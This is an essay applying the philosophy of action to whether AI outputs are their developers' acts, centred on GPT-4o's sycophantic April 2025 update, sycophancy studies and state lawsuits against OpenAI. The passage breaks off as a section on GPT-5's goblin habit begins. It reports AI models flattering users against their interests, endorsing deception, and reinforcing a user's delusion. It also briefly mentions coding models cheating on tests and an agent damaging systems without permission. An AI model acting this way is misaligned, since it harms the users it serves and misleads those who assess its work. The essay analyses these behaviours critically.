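# Unintended behaviors of AI models and the claim that outputs are their developers' acts

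## What it means to call a model's output its developer's act

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models and sell access to them, as chatbots that hold conversations and as agents that write software or operate a computer for a customer. When a chatbot gives ruinous advice, or an agent damages a system it had no permission to access, people often say that the company did it. They reason that the model is a made thing with no agency of its own, so its outputs are ultimately its makers' doings. This position is the artifact view. Developer authorship is the claim, usually drawn from the artifact view, that a model's output is an act of the company that trained and released the model.

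Deployed AI models do things that their developers did not intend and sometimes tried hard to stop. For example, chatbots have flattered users who needed criticism, and coding models have cheated on the tests meant to check their work. Calling such behavior the developer's act sounds strange, because the developer neither planned it nor managed to eliminate it. Whether the claim is false depends partly on how models come to behave as they do and partly on what an act is.

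Whether a model's output is its developer's act is a separate question from who is to blame for the output and who must pay for the harm. Much confusion comes from answering one of these questions and treating the others as settled.

### How a developer makes a model

An ordinary program follows instructions that a programmer wrote. If a payroll system underpays people on the thirty-first, somebody can find the faulty line and change it. If a language model flatters users about their business plans, there is no such line to change. Its developer builds it in stages, and during most stages shapes its behavior without spelling it out.

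In pretraining, the first stage, the developer collects an enormous body of text from websites, books and computer code, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then calculates a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, then repeats the process with more text. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any kind of writing, from a legal brief to a fraudulent sales letter, although nobody chose these abilities one at a time.

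Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. The developer pays people to write sample conversations in which an assistant answers questions well, and the same procedure adjusts the model's weights so that it answers in a similar way. The examples cover only a small part of what users will ask. On other questions, the model's behavior depends on how it generalizes from the examples, which the developer can influence but not dictate.

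The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to one request, and a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, called the reward signal. The training program then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The reward signal may come from human raters, from a second model that predicts what raters would prefer, or from an automatic check such as whether code passes its tests. It doesn't include the reasons for the score. Suppose raters who compare two comments on a weak poem choose the kinder one 55 times in 100. No rater wrote a rule to flatter people, and many would object to one, but the scores still favor flattery, and after enough rounds of training the model does too. This tendency to please or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests is called sycophancy.

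Finally, the developer writes a system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Here the developer does state rules in plain English. But the system prompt does not change the weights, and how far the model follows a line such as "do not flatter the user" is a product of the earlier training.

A learned disposition is a tendency that a model acquired in training and that nobody wrote into it as a rule. Engineers generally can't identify these dispositions by inspecting the model's weights. They find them by testing, and tests cover only a small fraction of what users will type. Most chatbots also pick each token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. To remove a disposition, the developer has to train the model further or write another instruction, and both are as indirect as the process that produced the disposition. A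 failed correction is an attempt that leaves the behavior wholly or partly in place.

### The artifact view and its defenders

Deborah Johnson's *Computer systems: Moral entities but not moral agents* (2006) defended the artifact view long before today's chatbots, though with learning machines in mind. Johnson starts from a standard account of action with five conditions. The agent has an internal mental state, consisting of beliefs, desires and what she calls an "intending to act". There is an outward event, such as a bodily movement. The internal state causes that event, the event has an effect, and the effect falls on someone whom it can help or harm. Computers plausibly meet every condition except the one about mental states. Johnson puts most weight on the intending. John and Jack may have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, and each may have a gun within reach, but only John shoots.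 John differs from Jack in intending to act, which Johnson traces to human freedom.

She considers the reply that neural networks are also unpredictable, and so perhaps free in some sense. She answers that we have no way of knowing whether their unpredictability resembles ours in the morally relevant respect. This is a fair reason to doubt that computers are agents, but it does not support her further conclusion that they never can be.

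Denying that a model is an agent is not enough to make its developer the author of its outputs, since a thunderstorm is not an agent either and has no author. Johnson addresses this by contrasting artifacts with natural objects. Designers make an artifact to respond to certain inputs in certain ways, and this directedness, which she calls the artifact's intentionality, remains after their work is done. Her example is a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. Neither the designer nor the soldier who laid it meant to kill that child, but the explosion resulted from what they both did on purpose, and Johnson thinks it is a mistake to treat it like a natural event such as a rockfall.

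Johnson then considers a harder case, a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them, and learns better methods as it goes. After a while, its designer and its user no longer know exactly how it works. Johnson holds that their ignorance "makes no difference here". In her view, the program learns as somebody programmed it to learn, and its makers have simply engaged in risky behavior.

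This passage, the one a defender of developer authorship would most like to apply to chatbots, does not transfer cleanly to them. The designer of Johnson's program wanted it to break into computers, and the program learned only how to do so. A sycophantic chatbot departs from what its developer intended. Johnson's conclusion is also more modest than developer authorship. In her account the designer, the artifact and the user act together, so the designer and the user each have a share in the action.

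Joanna Bryson (2010), in *Robots should be slaves*, states the view with fewer qualifications. She argues that we own robots and determine their goals and behavior, either directly or by specifying how they acquire their intelligence. The second route includes training. In slides for the *Ethics panel* at IJCAI, an international AI conference, Bryson calls this relation "our authorship" and contrasts it with our relation to humans and other evolved systems. A developer determines a model's behavior in the sense that its choices of data and reward signal cause that behavior. It does not follow that the developer decided what the behavior would be, and a failed attempt to correct it is good evidence that the developer did not. Simon Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, faces the same difficulty. He allows that machines may make choices but holds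 that their designers fix the beliefs and desires behind those choices in advance. This describes a hand-built system well, but is much less obviously true of a tendency that the developer discovered after release.

Another defense starts from language. The essay *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, published on nonsite.org, argues that a model's sentences can be true or false, even though the model has no intentions, because they get their purpose from its designers. A thermostat's reading of 70.3 degrees can be true, though the thermostat has no thoughts about the weather, because its makers designed it to show the temperature. Designers likewise built language models to give true answers to questions, whereas a machine that formed by accident would have no such purpose, even if it produced the same strings. The essay relies on ChatGPT's own description of how it processes text, which is weak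 evidence, but the argument about purpose does not depend on that description.

The thermostat example suggests that a model's designers are not necessarily the ones speaking, even if its words have meaning only because of what they intended. When a thermostat sticks at 70 in a freezing room, its display is false, but nobody thinks the manufacturer has asserted that the room is warm. Another example in the essay, an automatic e-mail from a bank to a customer named Samuel, better supports developer authorship. No employee has Samuel in mind, yet the message is about him because of the general intentions of the people who set the system up, and most of us would readily say that the bank wrote to him. A chatbot's reply is like the bank's e-mail in that it addresses a person, and like the stuck thermostat when it goes wrong in a way that defeats its purpose.

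### One event, several descriptions

Philosophers of action have debated similar questions for decades, mostly about people rather than machines. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man moving his arm up and down to work a pump. By moving his arm, he is pumping water, refilling a house's water supply and, because the water contains poison, poisoning the people inside. These are all true descriptions of a single action.

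Anscombe identifies what a person is doing intentionally by asking him why he is doing it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* illustrates this with a man pumping poisoned water to the people in a house. He moves his arm because he is pumping, and he pumps because he is replenishing the house's water. If he doesn't know about the poison, the question "why are you poisoning them?" does not apply, though he is still poisoning them unintentionally. The entry's other example is Oedipus, who with a single blow strikes a man intentionally and his own father unintentionally. An act is thus intentional under some descriptions and not under others, so the question of whether it was intentional is incomplete unless it specifies a description.

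Under Donald Davidson's test of agency, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* reports it, a bodily movement is an action if it is intentional under at least one description, and every other true description of it then describes the same action. Davidson's usual example is a man who flips a switch, turns on the light, and unknowingly warns a prowler that someone is home. Luca Ferrero, in *Intention*, a chapter on Davidson's philosophy, points out that alerting the prowler is something the man did, even though no thought of the prowler played any part in his reasons.

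Davidson also used three ways of spilling coffee to show where agency stops. I can spill it on purpose. I can tip out my cup believing it holds tea, in which case spilling the coffee is my act but is unintentional. Or you can jog my elbow, in which case the spilling is not my act, even though "I spilled the coffee" is still correct English. The tea mistake differs from the jogged elbow in that I intentionally tipped out the cup.

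Some verbs, including Davidson's examples of asserting, cheating and lying, describe only intentional actions. A company can mislead its customers unintentionally through a chatbot, but it has lied to them only if someone there meant to deceive. Choosing a verb like "lied" can therefore prejudge whether the company acted intentionally.

The remaining idea is the accordion effect, which the philosopher Joel Feinberg named in 1965. We can squeeze the description of an act down to a movement or stretch it to include what the movement caused. In an example from Feinberg, cited in *What is the accordion effect?* (Fockner, 2013), Peter opens a door, which startles Paul, who has a heart attack and dies. We can say that Peter opened a door, that he startled Paul, or that he killed him. In Davidson's version, an agent causes whatever his actions cause.

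Feinberg's version is narrower, at least as the philosopher Michael Bratman reconstructed it. It requires a specific causal verb, as "kill" stands for causing a death, and it often fails when the effect passes through another person. For example, making someone move his finger is not the same as moving his finger. Fockner thinks Feinberg and Davidson differ only in direction, because Feinberg was analyzing sentences about action to find the causal claims in them, while later writers extended descriptions of an action to include its later effects. Even if that is right, the exception for other people remains, and it is the one that matters for chatbots. Whether the accordion effect extends from a developer's decisions to a model's output depends on whether anything in between counts as another agent. The user clearly does, though on the artifact view the model does not.

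### A chatbot praises a bad business plan

Suppose a man wants to borrow against his house to open an umbrella shop in a desert town. He describes the plan to a chatbot, which replies that the idea is brilliant and that he should trust his instincts. The company that made the chatbot trained it partly on users' ratings, but the company's published rules forbid empty praise. The man borrows the money, opens the shop and loses the house. What the company did can be described in several ways.

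| Description | Did the company do it? | Intentionally? |
|---|---|---|
| Ran a service that answers people's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Rewarded answers that users rated highly | Yes | Yes |
| Sent this man a reply | Yes | Yes, in the way that a bank writes to a customer |
| Encouraged him | Yes | Probably, if it trained the model to be warm |
| Praised a bad plan | Yes, on Davidson's account | No |
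| Lied to him | No | Nobody meant to deceive him |
| Lost him his house | Doubtful, since he made the decision himself | No |

Most of the dispute concerns the row about praising a bad plan. The company intentionally ran the service, and running it caused the praise to appear on the man's screen. By Davidson's test, that is enough to make the praise the company's act, even though the training took place months earlier. Davidson thought that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature". In his example, a queen who poisons a king has finished her deed once she has poured the poison, however long it takes to work.

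The verb "praise" is still open to objection. Killing someone is causing their death, but praising someone takes more than causing them to read kind words. When a father receives a card reading "World's Best Father", the person who sent it has praised him, but the printer who produced it has not. I think the company is more closely connected to the chatbot's praise than the printer is to the card's, because there is no sender apart from the company, and the man asked for an opinion from a service that the company offers for that purpose. Anyone who disagrees can reword the row more cautiously as "gave him a misleading appraisal", and the verdict will be the same.

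A further complication is that a company's employees know different things about its model. A tester may know that the model flatters, while the engineer who adjusts the reward signal knows only that ratings went up. Lisa Herzog (2025), in *AI, proofing, and the meaning of what we do*, observes that in work generally, we can hand parts of an action to other people who do not know what else the action amounts to. Courtenage notes that philosophers generally take companies to be moral agents, and anyone who attributes outputs to developers as their acts has to assume something similar. Even so, a company may act intentionally under a description that no single employee could give in full.

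Suppose the company had known before release that its training made the model more sycophantic, and released it anyway because customers liked it. Ferrero describes an electrician who switches on a lamp solely to test a circuit, knowing that the room will light up. Unlike the man with the prowler, she cannot say she had no idea. Davidson left her case open, and philosophers disagree about whether to call an effect intentional when someone foresees it but does not aim at it. A developer that knows about a disposition and releases the model anyway is in roughly the same position as the electrician.

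### Three strengths of developer authorship

"The output is the developer's act" can therefore mean three things, and an objection that sinks one of them may leave the others afloat.

Causal authorship, the weakest claim, holds that the output is an effect of something the developer did. Without the pretraining, the ratings and the release, the man would not have received that reply. Almost nobody denies this, but by itself it commits us to little, since his reading the reply also depended on things his parents did.

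Unintentional authorship means that the output is something the developer did without meaning to, as when Oedipus struck his father. The developer must have done something intentionally, and the accordion effect must allow that act to be redescribed to include the output. Davidson's version of the effect is so generous that causal authorship is nearly enough for unintentional authorship. The two differ when another agent intervenes. If a thief steals the weights, retrains the model to defraud pensioners and runs it from a rented server, the frauds are still effects of the original training, but few people would say that the developer defrauded anyone.

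Intentional authorship is the claim that the developer did the thing intentionally, under the description in dispute. That qualification is essential because a company always does something intentionally when its chatbot replies. A critic who argues that the company meant to flatter a user because it meant to release the chatbot has changed the description. A defender makes the opposite mistake by arguing that the reply was not the company's act because the company did not mean to flatter the user.

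People can easily overstate what a company intended, even when the result suits it. The Stanford Encyclopedia repeats Davidson's story of a gunman who misses his victim by a mile, but the noise of the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. The gunman wanted the man dead and his shot caused the death, yet it seems wrong to say that he killed him intentionally, because the death did not happen as he planned. A company that wanted satisfied customers, and got them through flattery it never planned, is in roughly the same position. Its customers' satisfaction does not show that it meant to please them through flattery.

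### Authorship, blame and payment

Calling an output its developer's act does not imply that the developer behaved badly. Oedipus struck his father, but most readers don't blame him for the fact that the man was his father. A careful driver who hits a child running out from between parked cars did hit the child, but may deserve no blame.

A person can also be to blame for something that was not their act. The entry *Philosophy of action applied to ethics and law* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we may praise or blame a person even when no event is that person's action, and that culpability depends on things such as what someone foresaw as well as on what they did intentionally. The philosopher Blomberg discusses a man, Stringer, who gets another man, Omar, to kill a third. Blomberg argues that Stringer can be fully blameworthy for the killing even if he did not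 kill anyone. A developer could be in Stringer's position even if models are agents in their own right. So a developer may still have to answer for an output that is not its act, contrary to what the artifact view's opponents sometimes fear and companies may sometimes hope.

Knowledge is the usual test of blame for unintended results. *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching page from the University of Notre Dame's God and the Good Life, says we need to ask whether people knew, or should have known, that a description applied to what they were doing. Whether they should have known is a matter of care and diligence, which are irrelevant to whose act it was. Separating blame from the question of whose act it was also resolves an apparent conflict in Johnson's paper. She writes early on that we do not hold people responsible for consequences they could not foresee, and later that the ignorance of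 the designer of the infecting program makes no difference. The first remark is about responsibility and the second is about who took part in the action, so she can hold both. She does go on to fault the designer for running a risk.

Whether someone must pay for a harm is a separate question from whether they committed the harmful act. In many countries the maker of a defective product must compensate an injured buyer even if the buyer cannot show carelessness, and an employer must pay for certain wrongs that employees commit at work. Legislators adopt such rules to spread losses and encourage caution. An employer can therefore owe compensation for a delivery driver's collision without having driven the vehicle. For the same reason, a court order requiring an AI company to pay compensation for a model's output is poor evidence that the output was the company's act.

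### The two arguments against developer authorship

The case against developer authorship usually takes one of two forms. The argument from unforeseeability runs as follows.

1. The model produced the output because of a learned disposition that the developer neither wrote nor intended.
2. When it released the model, the developer could not have foreseen the output.
3. If an agent could not have foreseen a result of what it did, that result is not the agent's act.
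4. So the output is not the developer's act.

The claim that a developer could not have foreseen an output can mean that it could not have foreseen that kind of behavior, or only that it could not have foreseen that particular output. A developer that trains a model on users' ratings can expect some flattery, for example, but cannot predict a particular flattering reply. If failing to foresee the particular output were enough to show that it was not the developer's act, hardly any output would count as one, including good ones such as sound medical advice. The argument is therefore worth considering only when the kind of behavior was unforeseeable, which has to be decided case by case from the evidence.

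Even if the output was unforeseeable, the argument still depends on the principle that what an agent could not have foreseen is not the agent's act. That principle is false for causal authorship, because people can cause things they could not have foreseen. It is also hard to defend for unintentional authorship. Peter had no reason to expect that opening a door would kill Paul, and the prowler example is meant to show that the things we do include effects we don't know about. The principle does hold for intentional authorship, since one cannot intentionally do something under a description that one could not have known to apply. So the argument from unforeseeability can rule out intentional authorship but, on the standard theory of action, nothing else. Ruling out more would require a reason to think that Davidson's accordion effect counts too many consequences as things the agent did. Andreas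 Matthias's argument about learning machines, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarizes, concerns whether we can reasonably hold people responsible for what they cannot control, so it bears primarily on blame.

The argument from failed correction replaces ignorance with effort.

1. The developer identified a disposition in the model and made a serious attempt to remove it.
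2. The disposition survived, wholly or in part, and produced the output.
3. If an agent made a serious attempt to prevent a result and the result came about anyway, it is not the agent's act.
4. So the output is not the developer's act.

This is the better argument about purpose, since a developer that spent weeks trying to stop its model from flattering people was presumably not aiming at flattery. But the attempt also shows that the developer knew about the problem. Once it has tried to remove a disposition and seen it survive, it can no longer argue that further instances of that kind were unforeseeable. If it keeps selling the model, it moves from the position of the man with the prowler to that of Ferrero's electrician. The attempt still defeats the claim that the developer aimed at the flattery, but whether it defeats intentional authorship altogether depends on whether effects that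 an agent foresees and accepts count as intentional. The timing of the output and the developer's beliefs about its fix also matter. A developer that tested a correction carefully and had good reason to think it had worked is back in the position of someone who did not know.

A model's output can still be its developer's unintentional act when the developer has tried and failed to correct the behavior. One objection is that a developer does not control a behavior it cannot stop, and that what we do not control is not our act. Davidson's example of a person who spills something because their elbow is jogged may seem to support this. But that person was not intentionally doing anything that could also be described as spilling, whereas the developer intentionally trained the model, released it and kept it running. Similarly, a driver whose brakes fail after she has had them repaired still hits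 the car in front, even though we excuse her.

A dog is a better comparison for the critic. An owner may spend months training a dog not to bite, but when it bites the postman, no one says that the owner bit him. The dog did the biting, so the bite would not be the owner's act even if there had been no training. The argument from failed correction therefore counts against unintentional authorship only with the further premise that the model is enough like the dog to be the one that acted. The artifact view denies this premise, and its defenders add that there is no other candidate for the author. Causal authorship is unaffected, since the owner's training, good or bad, still influenced how the dog behaves.

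## GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025

For a few days in late April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made the chatbot praise its users far more than usual. The updated model also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI soon withdrew the update. Most of what outsiders know comes from two postmortems by the company, the brief *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the fuller *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which followed on May 2. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the postmortems' account of the training, but they include some admissions that the company had no reason to invent.

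### How the update went out

OpenAI's engineers update a model like GPT-4o by trying many small adjustments to its training separately, then combining the promising ones. In April they wanted to make better use of recent data, user feedback, and memory, a feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies.

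GPT-4o's training already combined several weighted reward signals. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the primary signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, since users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish the reward weights.

Changes that look harmless separately can together make training favor flattery, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while users' approval scores them at 0.5 and 0.7. If approval has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the honest answer leads by 0.3(1 − w) − 0.2w, or 0.3 − 0.5w, so it scores higher as long as w is below 0.6. If w starts at zero and two changes each add 0.35, an engineer who tested either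 change alone would find that the honest answer still scored higher. Both changes together raise w to 0.7, and training then favors the flattering answer.

Before launch, OpenAI tested the combined model with offline evaluations, which use prepared sets of questions, and A/B tests, which measured ratings and usage among a small number of users. Both generally looked good. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release said that its behavior felt "slightly off", although the change in tone and style worried them more than flattery did. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

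OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a blog post also called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was to let automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. The A/B tests were weaker evidence than they appeared. People will like a new model if it gives better answers or if it flatters them, so their approval does little to show which has happened. OpenAI had also just trained the model on users' approval and was now grading it partly on users' approval, so the A/B tests couldn't reveal a fault in that standard.

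### What people already knew about sycophancy

Researchers had been measuring sycophancy for more than two years by then. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models a user's short biography and then a question on which people like that user tend to hold a particular view. The largest models' answers matched the user's view more than 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and about language research. Models that had only been pretrained did this too, so human ratings cannot be the only cause.

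The best-known study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) by Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues, tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When the researchers asked for comments on a poem or an argument, the chatbots were kinder if the researchers said they liked it and harsher if they said they disliked it. In another test, the researchers asked factual questions and responded to each answer by saying they didn't think it was right. Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When the researchers suggested a wrong answer along with the question, the accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 fell by as much as 27%.

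Sharma and colleagues then looked for the cause in the training data. They took 15,000 pairs of answers in which a human rater had preferred one to the other, labeled each answer for features such as truthfulness and politeness, and estimated how well each feature predicted the rater's choice. Whether an answer matched the user's existing beliefs was among the best predictors. They also examined Claude 2's preference model, the program that scores answers in place of human raters during training. When a user believed something false, the model scored a well-written answer agreeing with the user above a plain correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that also explained the error above the flattering answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the flattering answer higher nearly half the time.

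The chatbots in that study are long obsolete, but anyone adding a reward signal based on users' approval in 2025 could have read there that such signals tend to reward agreement. OpenAI already knew of this risk. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI also acknowledged that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and that it had research under way on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot. None of this research was yet part of its release process.

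The tendency outlasted the update and was not limited to OpenAI. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Myra Cheng and colleagues compared eleven models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In their experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use that model again. Newer models have since replaced those in the study, but developers have the same commercial incentive to flatter users. A group of state Attorneys General wrote to thirteen AI companies, including Anthropic and Google, about the rise of sycophantic outputs. According to Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026), 42 states served OpenAI with a subpoena on June 12, 2026, that asked about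 sycophancy among other things.

### Did OpenAI intend the flattery?

A person can knowingly cause something without intending it. Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) illustrates this with a standard pair of cases. A terror bomber bombs a school to kill the children and break the enemy's morale. A strategic bomber attacks a munitions factory, knowing that the children in the school next door will die. Both expect the same number of deaths. If the enemy moved the children away the night before, the terror bomber would have to find a new target, but the strategic bomber's plan would not change. The terror bomber intends the deaths because they are his means to his end, while the strategic bomber foresees them as a side effect. The strategic bomber may be just as much to blame, but for a different reason.

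Bratman's cases suggest a way to test whether OpenAI intended flattery as a means of winning approval. If the April model had earned as many thumbs-ups by giving clearer and more accurate answers, without flattery, OpenAI would not have needed to change its plan, as far as outsiders can tell. When flattery did appear, OpenAI withdrew the model four days after starting to release it, even though test users had liked it. Bad publicity may have contributed to that decision, but a company that had chosen flattery as its means of winning approval would more plausibly have toned it down than removed the whole update.

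In one sense, flattery was a means of raising the scores, since the training program made flattering answers more likely because they scored well. But a means is intended only if it is part of someone's plan. A training program has no plan, and the people who trained the model were aiming for answers that users would find helpful.

The possibility that the flattery was a foreseen side effect is harder to rule out. It would have been foreseen if the people who approved the launch believed that the new model would flatter users more than before. They knew that sycophancy was a risk in GPT-4o and that some testers disliked the new model's manner. By OpenAI's account, however, nobody connected the two, so the flattery was not foreseen. Similarly, a driver who knows that roads get icy in winter doesn't foresee a skid unless he believes that the bridge ahead is icy now. Evidence that someone at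 OpenAI had warned specifically of flattery and been overruled would change this conclusion, and the lawsuits against the company may yet produce some.

That leaves negligent oversight, which fits OpenAI's admissions better than the alternatives. The company knew of the hazard, had a written rule against it, and was adding a reward signal likely to increase it, but had no release test that would have detected it. In its defense, OpenAI had run four kinds of checks and had shipped earlier updates to the same model without an outcry. The size of the change may well have surprised everyone involved, which is a reason to blame the company less, but its direction was predictable from what OpenAI knew.

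### The chairman and the environment

Ordinary people do not always separate intention from foresight as Bratman does. The philosopher Joshua Knobe showed this in *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), for which he presented short stories to 78 people in a Manhattan park. In one story, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company's board that a new program will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the program, and it harms the environment. When Knobe asked whether the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, 82% said yes.

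Other people heard the same story with "help" in place of "harm". The chairman is again indifferent to the environment, but this time it benefits. Only 23% said he helped it intentionally, although his knowledge and motives were the same in both versions. Knobe found a similar difference in a second experiment, about an army lieutenant who orders his squad onto a hill. Across the two experiments, on a scale from 0 to 6, people gave the agents who did harm an average of 4.8 for blame, but those who did good only 1.4 for praise.

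Knobe concluded that people apply the concept of intentional action partly according to whether a side effect is good or bad. Some of his critics think people already want to blame the chairman, and call the harm intentional to justify blaming him. If the critics are right, someone who argues that OpenAI must be to blame because it flattered people intentionally may be calling the flattery intentional because they already want to blame the company.

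Even on Knobe's view, the result does not carry over to OpenAI without further evidence. The vice-president tells the chairman that the program will harm the environment, and the chairman says he doesn't care. For the cases to match, somebody would have had to tell OpenAI's managers that the update would raise ratings and make the model flatter people, and the managers would have had to be indifferent to the flattery. The expert testers' remark that something felt off falls well short of such a warning. The state of Florida, however, describes OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a way that, if accurate, would make them very similar to the chairman.

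### What the states allege

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) calls sycophancy a "design feature" meant to draw users into longer conversations regardless of truth or safety. The state argues that longer conversations gave OpenAI more training data and led people to buy more expensive subscriptions. When announcing the suit, the Attorney General's office accused the company of knowingly releasing ChatGPT while suppressing internal safety warnings.

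Most of Florida's evidence about what OpenAI knew does not concern the sycophantic update. The state cites a 2023 technical report in which OpenAI said that GPT-4 might give advice on committing crimes. It also alleges that the company moved up GPT-4o's original launch to beat Google by a day, that it compressed months of safety testing into a week, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. That launch was in May 2024, almost a year before the update. If the allegations are true, they are substantial evidence of how much care OpenAI took, but they don't show that anyone there planned or foresaw the flattery. OpenAI's admission that its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o is better evidence on that point.

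Florida cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no", as evidence that the agreeableness was deliberate. The ratio alone proves little, since many of the things people ask a chatbot deserve a yes. Profit is also weak evidence that OpenAI planned the flattery, since the company may have gained from it without intending it.

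Florida does not need to prove a plan to win. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* lists ten counts, including two for negligence and two for product liability. Negligence concerns whether OpenAI took reasonable care against a foreseeable harm, and the state says the harms were foreseeable. Under Florida's consumer protection law, a violation is "willful", and can cost up to $10,000, if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so carelessness can be enough. A verdict on those grounds would not settle whether OpenAI flattered anyone intentionally in the sense that matters for authorship.

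On October 14, 2026, eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states share lawyers, and their complaints have long passages in common (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice (Stanciuc 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*). Arkansas also alleges that OpenAI hid ChatGPT's safety risks (Stan 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*).

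These suits are mainly about deception. Their outcome may depend on whether judges and juries think OpenAI told the truth about its product, as the newsletter Platformer observed in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). People at OpenAI wrote its advertisements and safety promises, and nobody doubts that those are the company's acts. A court could find them misleading without deciding whose act a flattering reply is. Florida goes further by counting ChatGPT's use of "I" and its emotional language among OpenAI's own false representations, which amounts to claiming that OpenAI authored them.

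OpenAI has responded publicly by pointing to its safeguards. In a statement to NPR, quoted by News From The States, it said that minors need significant protection and that it has built this into its products, for example by predicting users' ages and giving parents tools to monitor their children's use. After the October suits, it said that "many other AI products lack" its age-specific protections, that no system can be perfect, and that it wants industry-wide policies. Neither statement addresses the charge that it designed ChatGPT to flatter.

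Platformer expects OpenAI to argue in court that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's outputs as speech, and that the people who came to harm were in crisis before they opened the app. The free speech defense could be awkward if OpenAI also wanted to disown the outputs, because claiming them as its own speech would assert the authorship that its defenders might otherwise deny. OpenAI could hold both positions if it relied instead on its users' right to receive speech.

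### How much the correction corrected

OpenAI made two corrections in April 2025. It first changed the system prompt as a stopgap, which it says reduced much of the harm. It then rolled back the update, a more thorough fix that removed the added flattery by restoring the earlier model rather than retraining the new one. OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

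The rollback only restored the earlier version of GPT-4o, however, which was also sycophantic. Florida's complaint tends to blur the difference between that earlier sycophancy and the update's. It links GPT-4o's "enhanced sycophancy" to the suicide of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old, and quotes OpenAI's admission that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". That admission was about the late April update, and Raine had died earlier that month. The complaint also describes Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT persuaded that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. His conversations took place in May 2025, after the rollback. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analyzed the logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

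So the correction largely removed the flattery that the update had added, but did much less to reduce the older tendency to flatter. The argument from failed correction does not apply to the four days of the update, because OpenAI did not try to remove the new flattery until Sunday night and then succeeded within two days. The argument from unforeseeability is only slightly stronger, because more flattery was a foreseeable result of rewarding approval. The claim of intentional authorship fails because OpenAI did not intend the flattery, but the replies can still be OpenAI's unintentional acts.

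The flattery that Brooks received is a different case. By May 2, OpenAI had published a detailed account of how its training could make GPT-4o sycophantic, and it continued to offer the earlier version of the model. From then on, OpenAI was closer to Ferrero's electrician, because it could no longer say that it had overlooked the possibility of flattery, even if it still did not want its model to flatter anyone.

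## The goblin habit in OpenAI's GPT-5 models, 2025 to 2026

The flattery case involves lawsuits and a death, and Knobe's experiments suggest that people more readily call a side effect intentional when it does harm. A sillier habit of OpenAI's later models makes it easier to consider authorship separately from blame. From November 2025, ChatGPT mentioned goblins more and more often, usually in metaphors and for no reason. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on April 29, 2026, describes how the company found the cause. Outsiders again have to rely on OpenAI's own account of its training, but the company had less reason to slant this account than the one about flattery.

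### How the goblins spread

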